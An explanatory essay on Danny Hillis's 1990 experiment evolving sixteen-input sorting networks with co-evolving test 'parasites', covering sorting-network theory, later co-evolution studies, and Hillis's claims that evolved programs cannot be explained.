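# Danny Hillis's evolved sorting networks and his argument about programs nobody can explain

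## Sorting networks, simulated evolution and the Connection Machine

Danny Hillis is an American computer designer who, around 1990, evolved computer programs instead of writing them. The programs sorted sixteen numbers. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, reported a best program of 65 steps, and one of 61 steps when the test cases also evolved, as "parasites" that scored points when a program failed on them. For decades afterwards, he said that he could read every step of such a program and still not explain why it worked. Both claims depend a good deal on the kind of program he evolved, the sorting network. Sorting networks are about the simplest programs that do anything useful, and people had been looking for short ones since the 1950s.

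Hillis studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). He wanted to build a machine that could think. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)* that he had decided AI would have to wait for large parallel computers, in which many processors work at the same time. Nobody made one, so he designed it himself. When the project outgrew what MIT would let a graduate student run, he founded Thinking Machines Corporation to finish it. The finished computer, the Connection Machine, had 65,536 small processors.

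### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any input of a given length in order. Each step, called a comparator, compares the values at two positions and swaps them (Hillis writes "exchange") if they are out of order. Most sorting programs choose each comparison based on the result of the last one, but a sorting network compares the same pairs of positions in the same order whatever the numbers are, which makes it easy to build as a circuit.

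The usual drawing shows the positions as horizontal wires. Write (1,2) for the comparator that joins wires 1 and 2 and leaves the smaller value on wire 1. Five comparators are enough for four wires, and here they are at work on the input 4, 2, 3, 1:

| Comparator | Values compared | Wires 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 4 and 2, swap | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| (3,4) | 3 and 1, swap | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
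| (1,3) | 2 and 1, swap | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| (2,4) | 4 and 3, swap | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| (2,3) | 3 and 2, swap | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

All five comparators happen to swap on this input. On others some of them do nothing.

It is easy to explain why this network works on every input. The first two comparators put each pair in order, so the smallest of the four numbers is on wire 1 or wire 3, and (1,3) moves it to wire 1. Similarly, (2,4) moves the largest to wire 4. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and (2,3) puts them in order. This explanation shows what each comparator is for. Hillis later claimed that he could find no such explanation for the networks his computer had evolved.

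A network's size is its number of comparators, which Hillis wanted to keep small. Its depth is its number of layers, where a layer is a group of comparators that touch different wires and so can run at the same time. The four-wire network has size 5 and depth 3.

### The zero-one principle

Testing a network on a few inputs proves little, and sixteen different numbers can arrive in 16! orders, about 21 trillion. The zero-one principle shortens the test, because a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers.

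To see why it holds, suppose a network fails to sort some list of numbers. Then somewhere in its output a larger number *a* comes before a smaller number *b*. Now suppose we replace every input number that is at least *a* with 1 and every smaller one with 0, and run the network again. A comparator puts the smaller of two values first. If a 0 meets a 1, the 0 stands for the smaller number, so the comparator arranges them just as it arranged the numbers. If two equal digits meet, their order makes no difference. So at every stage the 0s and 1s are what we would get by relabelling the numbers at that stage. The final output has a 1 where *a* was and a 0 where *b* was, with the 1 in front, so the network has failed to sort a sequence of 0s and 1s. Therefore, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers.

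In the worked example, relabelling 3 and 4 as 1 and the others as 0 turns the input 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0. The network sorts this into 0, 0, 1, 1, which is 1, 2, 3, 4 relabelled the same way.

With *n* wires there are 2^*n* sequences of 0s and 1s. A 16-input network therefore needs 2^16 = 65,536 tests, and passing them all proves that it is correct. Running the tests doesn't require knowing how the network works. (The Connection Machine had the same number of processors, but only because both numbers are powers of two.) Today the check is trivial for 16 inputs and quick for much larger networks. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a program that runs a 31-input network on all 2^31 sequences, about 2.1 billion, in 8 to 15 seconds.

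### The record for sixteen inputs

Hillis wrote that the sixteen-input case has "a long history of successive surprises". In 1962 R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson published a general method that needs 65 comparators at this size, and they conjectured that this was the minimum. Kenneth Batcher found a network with 63 in 1964, and Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth found the same network independently. Many people then thought 63 was the minimum. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year M. W. Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

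Batcher's method sorts each half of the input and then merges the halves. The four-wire network above uses this method, with two comparators to sort the halves and three to merge them. For *n* = 2^*p* inputs, the method uses (*p*² − *p* + 4)·2^(*p*−2) − 1 comparators, or 5 for four inputs, 19 for eight, 63 for sixteen and 191 for thirty-two. Hillis's paper gives a different formula, *n* log₂ *n* − 1. It gives the correct count for sixteen inputs, but the two formulas otherwise agree only for two inputs. For thirty-two inputs, his formula gives 159, while the smallest network listed in Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* uses 185. The error doesn't affect the experiment, which dealt only with sixteen inputs.

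Green built his network by hand, and according to *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks* (2018) it is not simply a combination of smaller sorting networks. Decades of computer search have failed to shorten it. Dobbelaere maintains a table of the best networks known, many of which come from SorterHunter, a program that evolves them. In its edition of April 2025 the smallest sixteen-input network still has 60 comparators. The example Dobbelaere prints came out of a computer search, and its last three layers are identical to Green's. (Green's design has ten layers. Anyone who wants nine can have them for one extra comparator.)

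Nobody has proved that 60 is the minimum. Exact minimum sizes are known only up to twelve inputs. Harder (2020) proved the minimums for eleven and twelve inputs, 35 and 39, in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*. Most lower bounds for larger networks come from a theorem in Van Voorhis (1972), *An Improved Lower Bound for Sorting Networks*. If S(*N*) is the smallest possible size for *N* inputs, then S(*N*) is at least S(*N* − 1) plus log₂ *N*, rounded up.

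The reason lies in the routes the smallest number can take through the network. It may enter on any of the *N* wires, and it always leaves on wire 1. Its possible routes join two at a time, at comparators, so they form a tree with *N* ends, and at least one route must pass through log₂ *N* comparators or more. If the smallest number takes that route, the result of every comparator along it is known in advance. One can therefore remove those comparators, along with the smallest number, and rewire the rest into a network that sorts the other *N* − 1 numbers. That network has at least S(*N* − 1) comparators.

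Each exact result for a small network thus raises the lower bound for all larger ones. When Hillis wrote, exact values were known only up to eight inputs, which need 19 comparators. Adding 4 for each further input gives a lower bound of 51 for sixteen inputs. *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2014) raised that bound to 53, and Harder's exact value of 39 for twelve inputs raised it to 55. In April 2025 Dobbelaere raised it to 57, following a suggestion by Jelmer Firet that builds on Van Voorhis's ideas. *Optimal sorting networks*, an entry in a list of open problems with a status check from August 2026, still gives the older bound for thirteen inputs, which implies only 55 for sixteen.

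If the lower bound of 57 is right, networks of 57, 58 or 59 comparators remain possible, though most specialists seem not to expect one. The entry *Minimal number of comparisons needed for n-element sorting network* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences includes a conjecture that the minimum for sixteen inputs is 60. *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks* puts the probability of this at almost 100%, based on computational experiments. However, Bose and Nelson were confident that the minimum was 65, and smaller networks were later found.

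AI systems have also started trying to improve these tables. In October 2026 Ganesan gave an autonomous agent the goal of beating any entry for 25 to 40 inputs. The agent picked 31 inputs, where the record of 180 comparators comes from deleting one wire of a 32-input network and no search had improved it. The agent worked without human help for 2 hours 38 minutes, at a cost of $7.59, and tied the record using evolutionary search programs it wrote itself. One attempt with 179 comparators sorted all but one of the 28,024 patterns that its opening layers had left unsorted, so it was not a valid sorting network. The run is not evidence about 16 inputs, which were outside its goal, and its small budget makes it only weak evidence about 31.

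### Simulated evolution

Each comparator on sixteen wires can connect any of 120 pairs, so there are 120^60 possible lists of 60 comparators, or more than 10^124. No computer can try them all. Simulated evolution, which is modeled on natural selection, is one of several methods for searching a space of that size.

The search starts with a population of candidates, many of them random and most of them bad. The computer scores the fitness of each one, which for a sorting network can be the share of test inputs it sorts correctly. Selection then discards the low scorers, and the survivors produce the next generation through mutation and crossover. Mutation makes a small random change, such as moving one comparator to a different pair of wires. Crossover, or recombination, joins part of one parent to part of another. The computer scores the new population, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or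 thousands of generations.

For this to work, the score has to give credit for partial success, which is easy to do with sorting networks. With no comparators, the four-wire network scores 5, because 5 of the 16 possible sequences of 0s and 1s are already in order. Adding its five comparators one at a time raises the score to 6, 7, 9, 12 and finally 16. A candidate with the first four comparators right and a useless fifth scores 12, and a mutation that changes the fifth to (2,3) completes the network.

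Crossover can make larger jumps. For example, one parent might be (1,2), (3,4), (1,2), (3,4), (1,2), which sorts 7 of the 16 sequences because its last three comparators only repeat earlier ones and have no effect. The other might be (2,3), (2,3), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3), which sorts 8. A child that takes its first two comparators from the first parent and its last three from the second is the correct network and sorts all 16. Most crossings gain much less, and many children are worse than both parents. The method needs only an occasional improvement, because selection keeps and copies it.

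That wastefulness is why a parallel machine suits the method. Scoring one candidate doesn't depend on the others, so thousands of processors can each score a different one at once, and Hillis notes that the same goes for mutation and recombination. His populations ranged from 512 individuals to about a million, and a typical experiment on the Connection Machine ran 100 to 1,000 generations a minute. With one network per processor, even the slower rate is about 6.5 million candidates a minute. Hardware is faster now, and one of Ganesan's search programs got through about 300,000 candidates a second on each processor core, or 18 million a minute.

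Simulated evolution, like other searches that proceed by small improvements, can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist. This is the method's main weakness, and greater speed does not fix it. Hillis promised only good solutions, not the best one, and admitted that nobody understood very well which problems suit the method. He thought one suitable kind was a problem in which adjusting each feature separately already improves the solution.

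Sorting networks are only partly like that. A short network may sort nearly every input and still have a fault that no single change can fix without causing another. A correct network can also be impossible to shorten by removing a single comparator. Ganesan's agent tried removing each of the 180 comparators of the 31-input record in turn, and every time the network stopped sorting correctly. If a network of 179 exists, reaching it from the record would require making several changes at once or passing through candidates that do not sort.

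## The 1990 experiment: evolving networks against evolving tests

Hillis expected this difficulty. He thought it might be easier to shorten a correct network that was slightly too long than to repair a short one that failed, so he wanted his networks to be able to grow longer before they became short. He gave each individual two copies of its genes, as animals have, and differences between the copies made the network longer.

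### How the networks evolved

Each individual had 15 pairs of chromosomes. A chromosome was a string of 32 bits, read as eight 4-bit numbers. Each number identified one of sixteen wires, and two numbers specified a comparator, so each chromosome encoded four comparators. The 15 pairs therefore had 60 sites, with one comparator at each site on each chromosome of the pair. To build the network, the computer went through the sites in order, adding one comparator where the two chromosomes matched and both where they differed. A network could therefore have between 60 and 120 comparators.

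Hillis chose 60 so that a network whose copies agreed everywhere would equal Green's record. The encoding didn't allow shorter networks, so the experiment could beat the record only if some comparators in a finished network turned out to do nothing.

The population had 65,536 individuals on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges joined. Each generation went as follows:

1. The computer built every network and scored it by the share of test inputs it sorted, using a random sample of inputs.
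2. Only the better-scoring half of the population could reproduce.
3. Each survivor produced a single set of chromosomes to pass on. For each of the 15 pairs, the computer picked a random crossover point and took everything before it from one copy and everything after it from the other. It then added about one mutation per thousand sites.
4. Survivors mated with others close by on the grid. The two partners exchanged their single sets, and their offspring took their places.

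In Hillis's experience, mating with neighbours worked better than mating at random, because it let the population divide into local groups.

The networks became short because of the way genes passed from parent to child, although the score did not reward shortness. If a network needed both comparators at a site where its two copies differed, it could pass on only one of them, and the child sorted badly unless the other parent supplied the missing one. A network whose copies matched passed on everything it needed. Over the generations the copies therefore tended to match, and each new match left one comparator where there had been two.

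### The head start

Most of the best sixteen-input networks known at the time began with the same 32 comparators, and Hillis wrote these into both copies of every individual in the first generation. The other 28 sites in each copy started out random. Two random comparators are seldom the same, so the first networks must have had close to 88 comparators (32 plus twice 28).

Hillis does not list the 32 comparators. In *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on co-evolution, Cartlidge (2004) identifies them as the opening of Green's network. In *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks*, Sergeev (2018) explains that this opening has four layers of eight comparators, which partly order the inputs in the shape of a four-dimensional cube.

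The 16 wires can be numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111. The first layer compares wires whose numbers differ only in the last digit, such as 0110 and 0111. The next three layers do the same for the other digits, and each comparator leaves the smaller value on the wire that has the 0. Each of these layers preserves the order set by earlier ones, because if *a* ≤ *b* and *c* ≤ *d*, then min(*a*, *c*) ≤ min(*b*, *d*) and max(*a*, *c*) ≤ max(*b*, *d*). After these four opening layers, changing a digit of a wire's number from 0 to 1 never leads to a wire with a smaller value.

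Now suppose the inputs are 0s and 1s. The sixteen wire numbers, written in binary, are the corners of a four-dimensional cube. The opening turns every input into a monotone labelling of the cube, meaning that changing a digit of the wire number from 0 to 1 never leads from a wire carrying 1 to a wire carrying 0. An input that is already monotone passes through unchanged, so the patterns that can still occur are exactly the monotone labellings.

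We can count them four wires at a time. *New Bounds on Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) notes that an opening of this kind leaves six patterns on four wires: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1111. We divide the sixteen wires into four groups by the first two digits of their numbers, and each group must have one of these six patterns. We say that one pattern lies below another if it has 1s only where the other does, so every pattern lies below itself. The pattern in group 00 must lie below those in groups 01 and 10, and both of those must lie below the pattern in group 11. Once we fix the patterns in groups 00 and 11, each middle group can have any of the *k* patterns between them, counting the two ends, so the middle groups together have *k*² choices.

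| *k* | Choices of lowest and highest pattern | Labellings (choices × *k*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 50 |
| 6 | 1 | 36 |
| Total | 20 | 168 |

Only 168 of the 65,536 patterns can still occur after the opening. Seventeen of these are already in order, one for each possible number of 1s, so the rest of the network has to sort the other 151. The search also has to find only 28 comparators, which cuts the number of possible lists from more than 10^124 to about 10^58.

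This is a big head start, though Cartlidge overstates it by writing that the 32 comparators sort the vast majority of inputs on their own. In Green's order, the two largest of sixteen different numbers reach the last two wires only if the first layer compares them with each other. The first layer compares only 8 of the 120 pairs of wires on which those two numbers can start, so the 32 comparators alone sort at most one list in fifteen.

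Fixing the opening has since become common practice, according to *Sorting Networks* (2015), and researchers often choose an opening by how few patterns it leaves. By that measure, some openings for 16 wires are better than Green's. Wang (2025), in *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels*, used the cube on 16 of the 28 wires and had a logic solver find the last seven layers. The resulting network was one layer shallower than the previous best, and the whole computation took less than 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

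A good sixteen-input network doesn't have to start with the full cube. Sergeev points to three computer searches, the earliest from 1995, that found other 60-comparator networks containing much less of the cube. Hillis did not report any runs without the head start. His results therefore show how well evolution completed a design whose first half people had supplied, but they give little evidence of how it would have done from scratch.

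### Runs with random tests

The first runs lasted up to 5,000 generations. Typically one good network, or a few with equal scores, appeared early and spread until their variants made up most of the population. When there were several, each took over its own region of the grid, and crosses between regions produced offspring that could not compete. The population then usually stopped improving. Despite the head start, the best network had 65 comparators, no fewer than Bose and Nelson's 1962 method.

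Hillis found that the populations in these runs were stuck at local optima and that the tests had become too easy. After the first few generations, nearly all the surviving networks sorted nearly all the random inputs, so the scores no longer showed which networks were better.

A sixteen-wire network might fail on only 10 of the 65,536 sequences of 0s and 1s. Twenty random tests would include at least one of those ten about 0.3% of the time, or once in roughly 330 generations. In the other generations, the faulty network would get the same score as a perfect one, so selection would not favor the perfect network.

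### Runs with parasites

Hillis tried changing the tests over time, changing them from place to place, and letting them evolve. He describes only the last, because it gave the most interesting results.

This version had two populations on the same grid. The hosts were sorting networks, and the parasites were sets of 10 to 20 test cases that evolved through the same cycle of selection, mutation and recombination. Each network was scored on how well it sorted the tests at its own location, and the parasite there scored one point for each test the network failed.

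The four-wire network shows how this works on a small scale. Without its last comparator, it fails on four of the 16 sequences: 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010. It therefore scores 75% when tested on all 16. But parasites that contain the four failures get the most points and leave the most offspring. Once they have replaced the other tests, the same network scores 0%, and a child that gains the missing comparator scores 100%.

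The effect is much larger for the sixteen-wire network with ten failures. On a complete test it scores 99.98%, so repairing it would barely raise its score. But a parasite that happens to contain one of the ten sequences scores a point while its neighbours score none. Its copies then spread to nearby networks with the same fault, and further mutation and recombination can bring more of the ten together in a single parasite, which has room for all of them.

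Evolving the tests also helps networks escape local optima. In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, Hillis compared a good but imperfect program to a climber on top of a small hill, with a higher mountain elsewhere. As the test cases evolve to exploit the program's faults, the hill shrinks until the climber has to move. The most common networks are affected most, because a fault shared by many neighbours supports many parasites. Rarer networks can then spread until they too become common enough to attract parasites.

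The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparators, four fewer than the best without them and one more than Green's. Hillis adds that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster than runs with random tests. Each network needed only a few tests per generation, so each generation took less time. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites were still changing after tens of thousands.

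He could also have dealt with the easy tests by running each network on the 151 unsorted patterns, which reveal every fault in a network that keeps the opening intact. But this would have taken between 7 and 15 times as many tests as one parasite contains, and it would have done nothing about local optima.

### What the paper leaves out

Hillis gives the best result for each method and almost no other data. He doesn't say how many runs he did, how much the results varied or how many random tests each network faced in the first runs. This makes the comparison between 65 and 61 hard to judge. The best of a hundred runs will usually beat the best of ten, even with the same method. The runs with parasites also seem to have lasted longer. That may not matter if the others did stop improving after a few hundred generations, but he shows no data for this.

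Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, accepts that the approach was new and valid but criticises Hillis's paper for not presenting or measuring its results properly. He calls its observations "rather intuitive and loose". That seems fair, although Hillis called the results preliminary. The evidence that parasites help in general therefore comes mostly from later experiments, which used controls and repeated runs.

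### When the parasites win too easily

Co-evolution can also fail through disengagement. If every parasite defeats every host, all the hosts have the same score, and so do all the parasites. Selection then cannot favor some individuals over others, and both populations drift. Sorting networks are particularly at risk because, at the start, hard tests are much easier to find than good networks.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, proposed making the parasites milder, because in nature a parasite that disables its host may have trouble spreading to the next one. Their milder parasites scored highest when their hosts still had a 25% success rate. They first tried this in a simple game won by the player with more 1s in a string of 100 bits. Each parasite had an advantage because it had two strings and could count a 1 from either. In a typical run with ordinary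 parasites, the two sides disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450 and lost most of the progress they had made. The two sides stayed engaged when the parasites were milder.

Cartlidge and Bullock then evolved networks of 45 comparators for thirteen inputs against parasites of 40 lists each, running each condition 30 times. The milder parasites led to clearly better networks in populations of 25, but the advantage shrank as the population grew to 100. This fits the explanation, since a large population is less likely to lose every contest. They called the results suggestive but not conclusive.

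Cartlidge later repeated the experiment with populations of up to 225 and added random tests as a control. In the thesis, a parasite's fitness is

*f* = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²,

where *x* is its score divided by the highest score any parasite achieved, and λ sets how harsh the parasites are. With λ = 1, the most successful parasite has the highest fitness, as in Hillis's experiment. With λ = 0.5, fitness is highest for a parasite that does half as well as the best one, and the best one gets nothing.

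When hosts met parasites from anywhere in the population, the harshest parasites did no better than random tests until the population reached 100. On a grid like Hillis's, milder parasites did better at every population size. Cartlidge suggests that parasites on a grid repeatedly meet the same families of hosts and specialise too closely in their faults. It isn't clear how far this applies to Hillis's experiment, which had 65,536 networks, sexual reproduction and a good opening, but the results suggest that his parasites might have done even better if they had been less harsh.

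### Why co-evolution succeeds

Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, tried to find out which part of the method does the work. The task was to evolve a formula that matched a given function at 676 points, to within 0.01 at each. A run succeeded if such a formula appeared within 500 generations and then survived for 50. There were 2,500 formulas on a grid, each parasite was a single point, and each of five methods had 50 runs:

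| Method | Points used to score each formula | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-evolution | The 9 nearest parasites | 39 (78%) |
| Global co-evolution | All 2,500 parasites | 26 (52%) |
| Random tests | 9 random points | 7 (14%) |
| Resource sharing | All 676, with more credit for those few formulas match | 6 (12%) |
| Complete testing | All 676, counted equally | 0 |

Using only a few tests helped a little, and so did resource sharing, which rewards formulas for being different from each other. Evolving tests helped far more, and worked best when they could adapt to the formulas around them. Complete testing never succeeded, even though it gives the most accurate scores. Under it, the formulas improved in small steps but never made the larger jumps that led to exact solutions.

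The size of the advantage is less certain. Williams was repeating a 1997 experiment by Ludo Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg, with 20 runs per method. In the original experiment, co-evolution succeeded 9 times and random tests 7 times, which is hardly a difference. Williams traced co-evolution's better result to starting the parasites at random points instead of all at the same one, but could not explain why random tests did so much worse than in the original.

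Pagie and Mitchell (2002), in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, found a larger gap in a different task. They evolved rules for updating a row of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. The rule is applied repeatedly, and sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of the three cells on either side. A good rule turns the whole row to 1s if most cells start as 1, and to 0s otherwise. When the tests evolved, 86 of 100 runs found a rule of the most sophisticated kind, compared with only 2 when the tests were random.

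Most runs with random tests stopped at a cruder rule, which expands a long block of 1s or 0s to fill the row. This often works because long blocks of 1s are more common in rows with many 1s. The evolving tests came to include misleading blocks, such as a run of 1s in a row that was mostly 0s, and the crude rules failed on them. When Pagie and Mitchell let only the proportion of 1s evolve and filled in the cells at random, the tests could no longer contain these misleading blocks, and successful runs fell from 86 to 23.

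Their parasites were also milder than they could have been. A test that defeated a rule scored more the further its proportion of 1s was from one half, which favored tests that should have been easy. This scoring, like the milder parasites in the sorting experiments, kept the tests from becoming too hard for the rules.

The rules that evolved against traps also did worse on ordinary random rows. The best rules from the 23 successful runs classified 80% of these rows correctly on average, compared with 76% for those that had evolved against traps. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that the latter had adapted to the unusual tests and so were less general. One can rule this out for a sixteen-input sorting network by running all 65,536 sequences, but a row of 149 cells has 2^149 possible starting states, far too many to check.

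## Hillis's claim that his evolved programs could not be explained

Hillis's 1990 paper does not say that the evolved networks were hard to understand. It includes a drawing of the 61-comparator network and compares its size with Green's, but does not discuss how the network works. Hillis made that claim in later accounts, although the idea behind it is older than the experiment.

### What Hillis said, from 1988 to 2024

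The idea goes back to "The Songs of Eden", Hillis's 1988 essay on intelligence as emergent behavior. He retold its story to Ferriss in December 2024. In the story, monkeys repeat each other's grunts, and catchy grunts spread. The monkeys get better at telling grunts apart, the grunts get better at helping monkeys, and eventually the grunts become human culture. Hillis predicted that AI might arise in a similar way, once people had built powerful enough machines and "infected" them with human culture. He told Ferriss that he had also predicted in the essay that we might never understand intelligence, and that making it might be easier than understanding it. If he remembers correctly, then two years before he published the sorting experiment, he already expected machines that nobody could explain.

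Hillis used the sorting programs as his example in *The Third Culture*, a 1995 book in which scientists talk about their work. In his chapter, which went online as *Close To The Singularity* (Hillis, 1996), he describes evolving a program that puts words in alphabetical order. The finished program sorts perfectly and far outperforms anything he could have written himself, but he is "unable to tell you how it works".

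Hillis returned to evolved sorting programs in *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998), a short introduction to computers. He also thought that systems designed by people could be hard to understand. In 1995 he said that even the Connection Machine's designers didn't really understand how its parts interacted. According to *Book Notes*, a reader's summary, *The Pattern on the Stone* makes a similar point about modern operating systems, which take thousands of people to write and which no single person fully understands.

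Hillis made his fullest statement of the claim in *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in October 2016. He said he could see every line of code in the programs but "couldn't tell you a story that explained why" those instructions sorted numbers perfectly. He also suggested that such a program might not be understandable at all.

By 2024 Hillis was applying this argument to current AI. He told Ferriss that nobody can really explain how ChatGPT reached a given conclusion. People can make up a story about it, he said, but they don't understand it the way they used to understand a computer's answers, because ChatGPT is partly designed and partly evolved and learned.

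### Differences from the paper

The 1995 account differs from the 1990 paper in almost every detail:

| | 1990 paper | 1995 account |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort sixteen numbers | Put words in alphabetical order |
| Starting programs | 32 good comparators, the rest random | Entirely random instructions |
| Population | 65,536 | A hundred million, as an example |
| Survivors per generation | Best 50% | Best 10% |
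| Time per generation | 60 to 600 milliseconds | A few milliseconds |
| Length of run | Up to tens of thousands of generations | Hundreds of thousands of generations |
| Result | One comparator more than the human record | Much better than he could write by hand |

The two results are compatible. Hillis may well have been unable to write a 61-comparator network himself, since Batcher's has 63 and only Green had done better than 61, with much effort. But a reader of the 1995 account would be unlikely to guess that people had supplied half of the program, or that Green had already written a shorter one.

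Hillis may have been describing other runs. In the paper, he mentions experiments with other population sizes and says he was applying the method to other problems. *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis*, a paper on the same kind of simulation, describes three ways of choosing survivors, one of which seemed to work better than keeping a fixed percentage. He may also have simplified the story for a general audience. Either way, the programs he remembered as inexplicable may not be the networks he published, which makes his claim harder to check.

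### Three claims in one

Hillis's remarks combine three claims: that he could not explain the programs, that nobody has explained them, and that no explanation simpler than the programs exists.

There is little reason to doubt that Hillis himself was unable to explain the programs, although he doesn't say how long he tried or what methods he used. It is harder to judge whether anyone else could. The drawing of the 61-comparator network has been available since 1990, but few people have had a reason to study it, because the network has more comparators than Green's and can be checked without an explanation. If nobody has explained it, that may only be because nobody was interested.

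The claim that no simpler explanation exists depends on what "simpler" means. It can't just mean "shorter", because almost any explanation is longer than the list of comparators itself. In Hillis's encoding a comparator takes 8 bits, so a list of 60 comparators fits into 60 bytes, about as much space as ten words of English. Even Batcher's network, which has a very regular, nested structure, is shorter to list than to explain. The formula that Wolfram Science prints for it works for any number of inputs, but at about 200 characters it is longer than the list of 63 comparators for sixteen inputs.

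A good explanation reduces the reasoning needed to understand a program, but it doesn't have to be shorter than the program. The explanation of the four-wire network in the first section is longer than the network, but it replaces sixteen tests with a short argument that covers every input, and it shows the purpose of each comparator.

Finding out what a comparator does is much easier than finding its purpose. You can delete it and see which inputs the network no longer sorts. Without (1,2), for example, the four-wire network fails on exactly two sequences, 1000 and 1011. These failures completely describe what the comparator contributes, but it would be hard to guess from them that (1,2) is there to make sure the smallest number is on wire 1 or wire 3. A computer could produce a similar list for every comparator in Hillis's network in well under a second, but he would still have lacked the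 kind of explanation he wanted.

### Understanding as storytelling

Hillis had a general reason for thinking there might be no such explanation. In the 2016 interview he said that people understand things by turning them into causes and effects, which he called "a kind of a storytelling technique". In his view, some things are too complex for a story that anyone could follow. He thought understanding might work mostly for simple, engineered or social things.

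In 2024 he went further and told Ferriss, "I don't believe in cause and effect." His example was Newton's equation *F* = *ma*. We usually read it to mean that a force causes a mass to accelerate. But it can also be written *m* = *F*/*a*, and one could just as well say that force and acceleration create mass. Both readings fit the equation equally well, and people choose the one that fits their intuitions. Hillis accepts that causal stories are useful, but thinks they describe how our minds work and not how the universe does.

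This argument may have some force in physics, but it doesn't fit sorting networks well. In the same conversation Hillis called the digital computer "the ultimate fantasy of putting together causes and effects", because it forces every signal to be 0 or 1 and then behaves almost exactly as a story of cause and effect says it should. A comparator has a definite effect on two wires, and anyone can remove it to see what changes. If an evolved network is hard to explain, a more likely reason is that it has no separate parts with distinct functions.

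Evolution can also produce things with such parts. In the next part of the 2016 interview, Hillis said that nature, much like an engineer, develops modules that interact in limited ways, with "causes and effects and boundaries", so that one module can improve without disturbing the next. This weakens his case that evolved things are beyond explanation. However, his experiment rewarded networks only for sorting their tests, so modules would have spread only if they helped networks sort.

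His other example was the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has simple behavior, can learn, and has only a few hundred neurons. Biologists know all of these neurons and how they are connected, yet Hillis said that we can't explain how the worm's nervous system works. He concluded that a complete map of the human brain's connections would not explain the brain either.

The worm example supports a weaker conclusion than Hillis drew. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully specify how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. It also omits chemical signals that pass between neurons with no direct connection. Part of the difficulty in explaining the worm is therefore missing information. Hillis's programs didn't have this problem, because a list of comparators specifies a sorting network completely. Biologists can also explain some of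 the worm's reflexes, such as how it backs away from a touch on the head, though they had no account of the whole animal when Hillis spoke.

The same is true of other evolved nervous systems. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* (1994) mentions scientist David Stork's analysis of the circuit that makes a crayfish flip its tail to escape. The circuit looks needlessly complicated, with a couple of loops that seem superfluous. You have to understand a circuit fairly well to say which parts are superfluous.

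### Green's network as a test

Green's 60-comparator network can be used to test whether short networks are hard to explain simply because they are short. A person designed it, and it is shorter than Hillis's network but has the same opening. Sergeev published an explanation of the rest of Green's network in 2018, 49 years after Green found it, and wrote that he knew of no earlier analysis.

The explanation starts from the order that the opening creates. Suppose the sixteen numbers are all different, and number the wires in binary as before. One wire number has no 1s, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has four. After the opening, changing a 0 in the wire number to a 1 always leads to a larger value. The smallest number is therefore already on wire 0000 and the largest on 1111. The network then proceeds as follows:

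| Step | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Opening | 32 |
| Sort the four wires with one 1, and separately the four with three 1s | 10 |
| Compare each wire with two 1s to its opposite, such as 0011 with 1100 | 3 |
| Sort two groups of four | 10 |
| Merge the two groups | 3 |
| Make one final comparison near each end | 2 |
| Total | 60 |

A number on a wire with two 1s is smaller than the numbers on two of the wires with three 1s, and smaller than the number on wire 1111. At least three numbers are larger, so it can't be the second or third largest overall. The second and third largest must be the top two of the four numbers on the wires with three 1s.

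The third largest of those four comes fourth or fifth overall. A number from further down can be larger only if its wire lies below both wires that held the larger pair and below neither of the other two. Exactly one wire meets this condition, for example 0011 if the larger pair was on 0111 and 1011. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the small numbers.

The network still has to sort eight numbers: the six on the wires with two 1s, the smallest of the four above them and the largest of the four below. It sorts these eight, then compares the largest of them with the number that comes fourth or fifth. After the matching comparison at the other end, all sixteen numbers are in order.

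Sorting eight numbers in no known order takes 19 comparators, which would bring the total to 63, the same as Batcher's network. Green needs only 16, because the opening has already partly ordered these eight. He saves comparators by comparing opposite wires, such as 0011 and 1100. The number on 0011 is larger than those on 0001 and 0010, and the number on 1100 is larger than those on 0100 and 1000, so the larger of the two exceeds all four numbers on the wires with one 1. Likewise, the smaller of the two is below all four numbers on the wires with three 1s.

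Green puts the three winners of these comparisons in an upper group with the smallest of the four numbers above them. The three losers go in a lower group with the largest of the four numbers below. Every number in the upper group is then larger than at least two in the lower group, and every number in the lower group is smaller than at least two in the upper. Sorting each group therefore puts the two largest and the two smallest of the eight in place. The four in between form two ordered pairs, which three comparators can merge.

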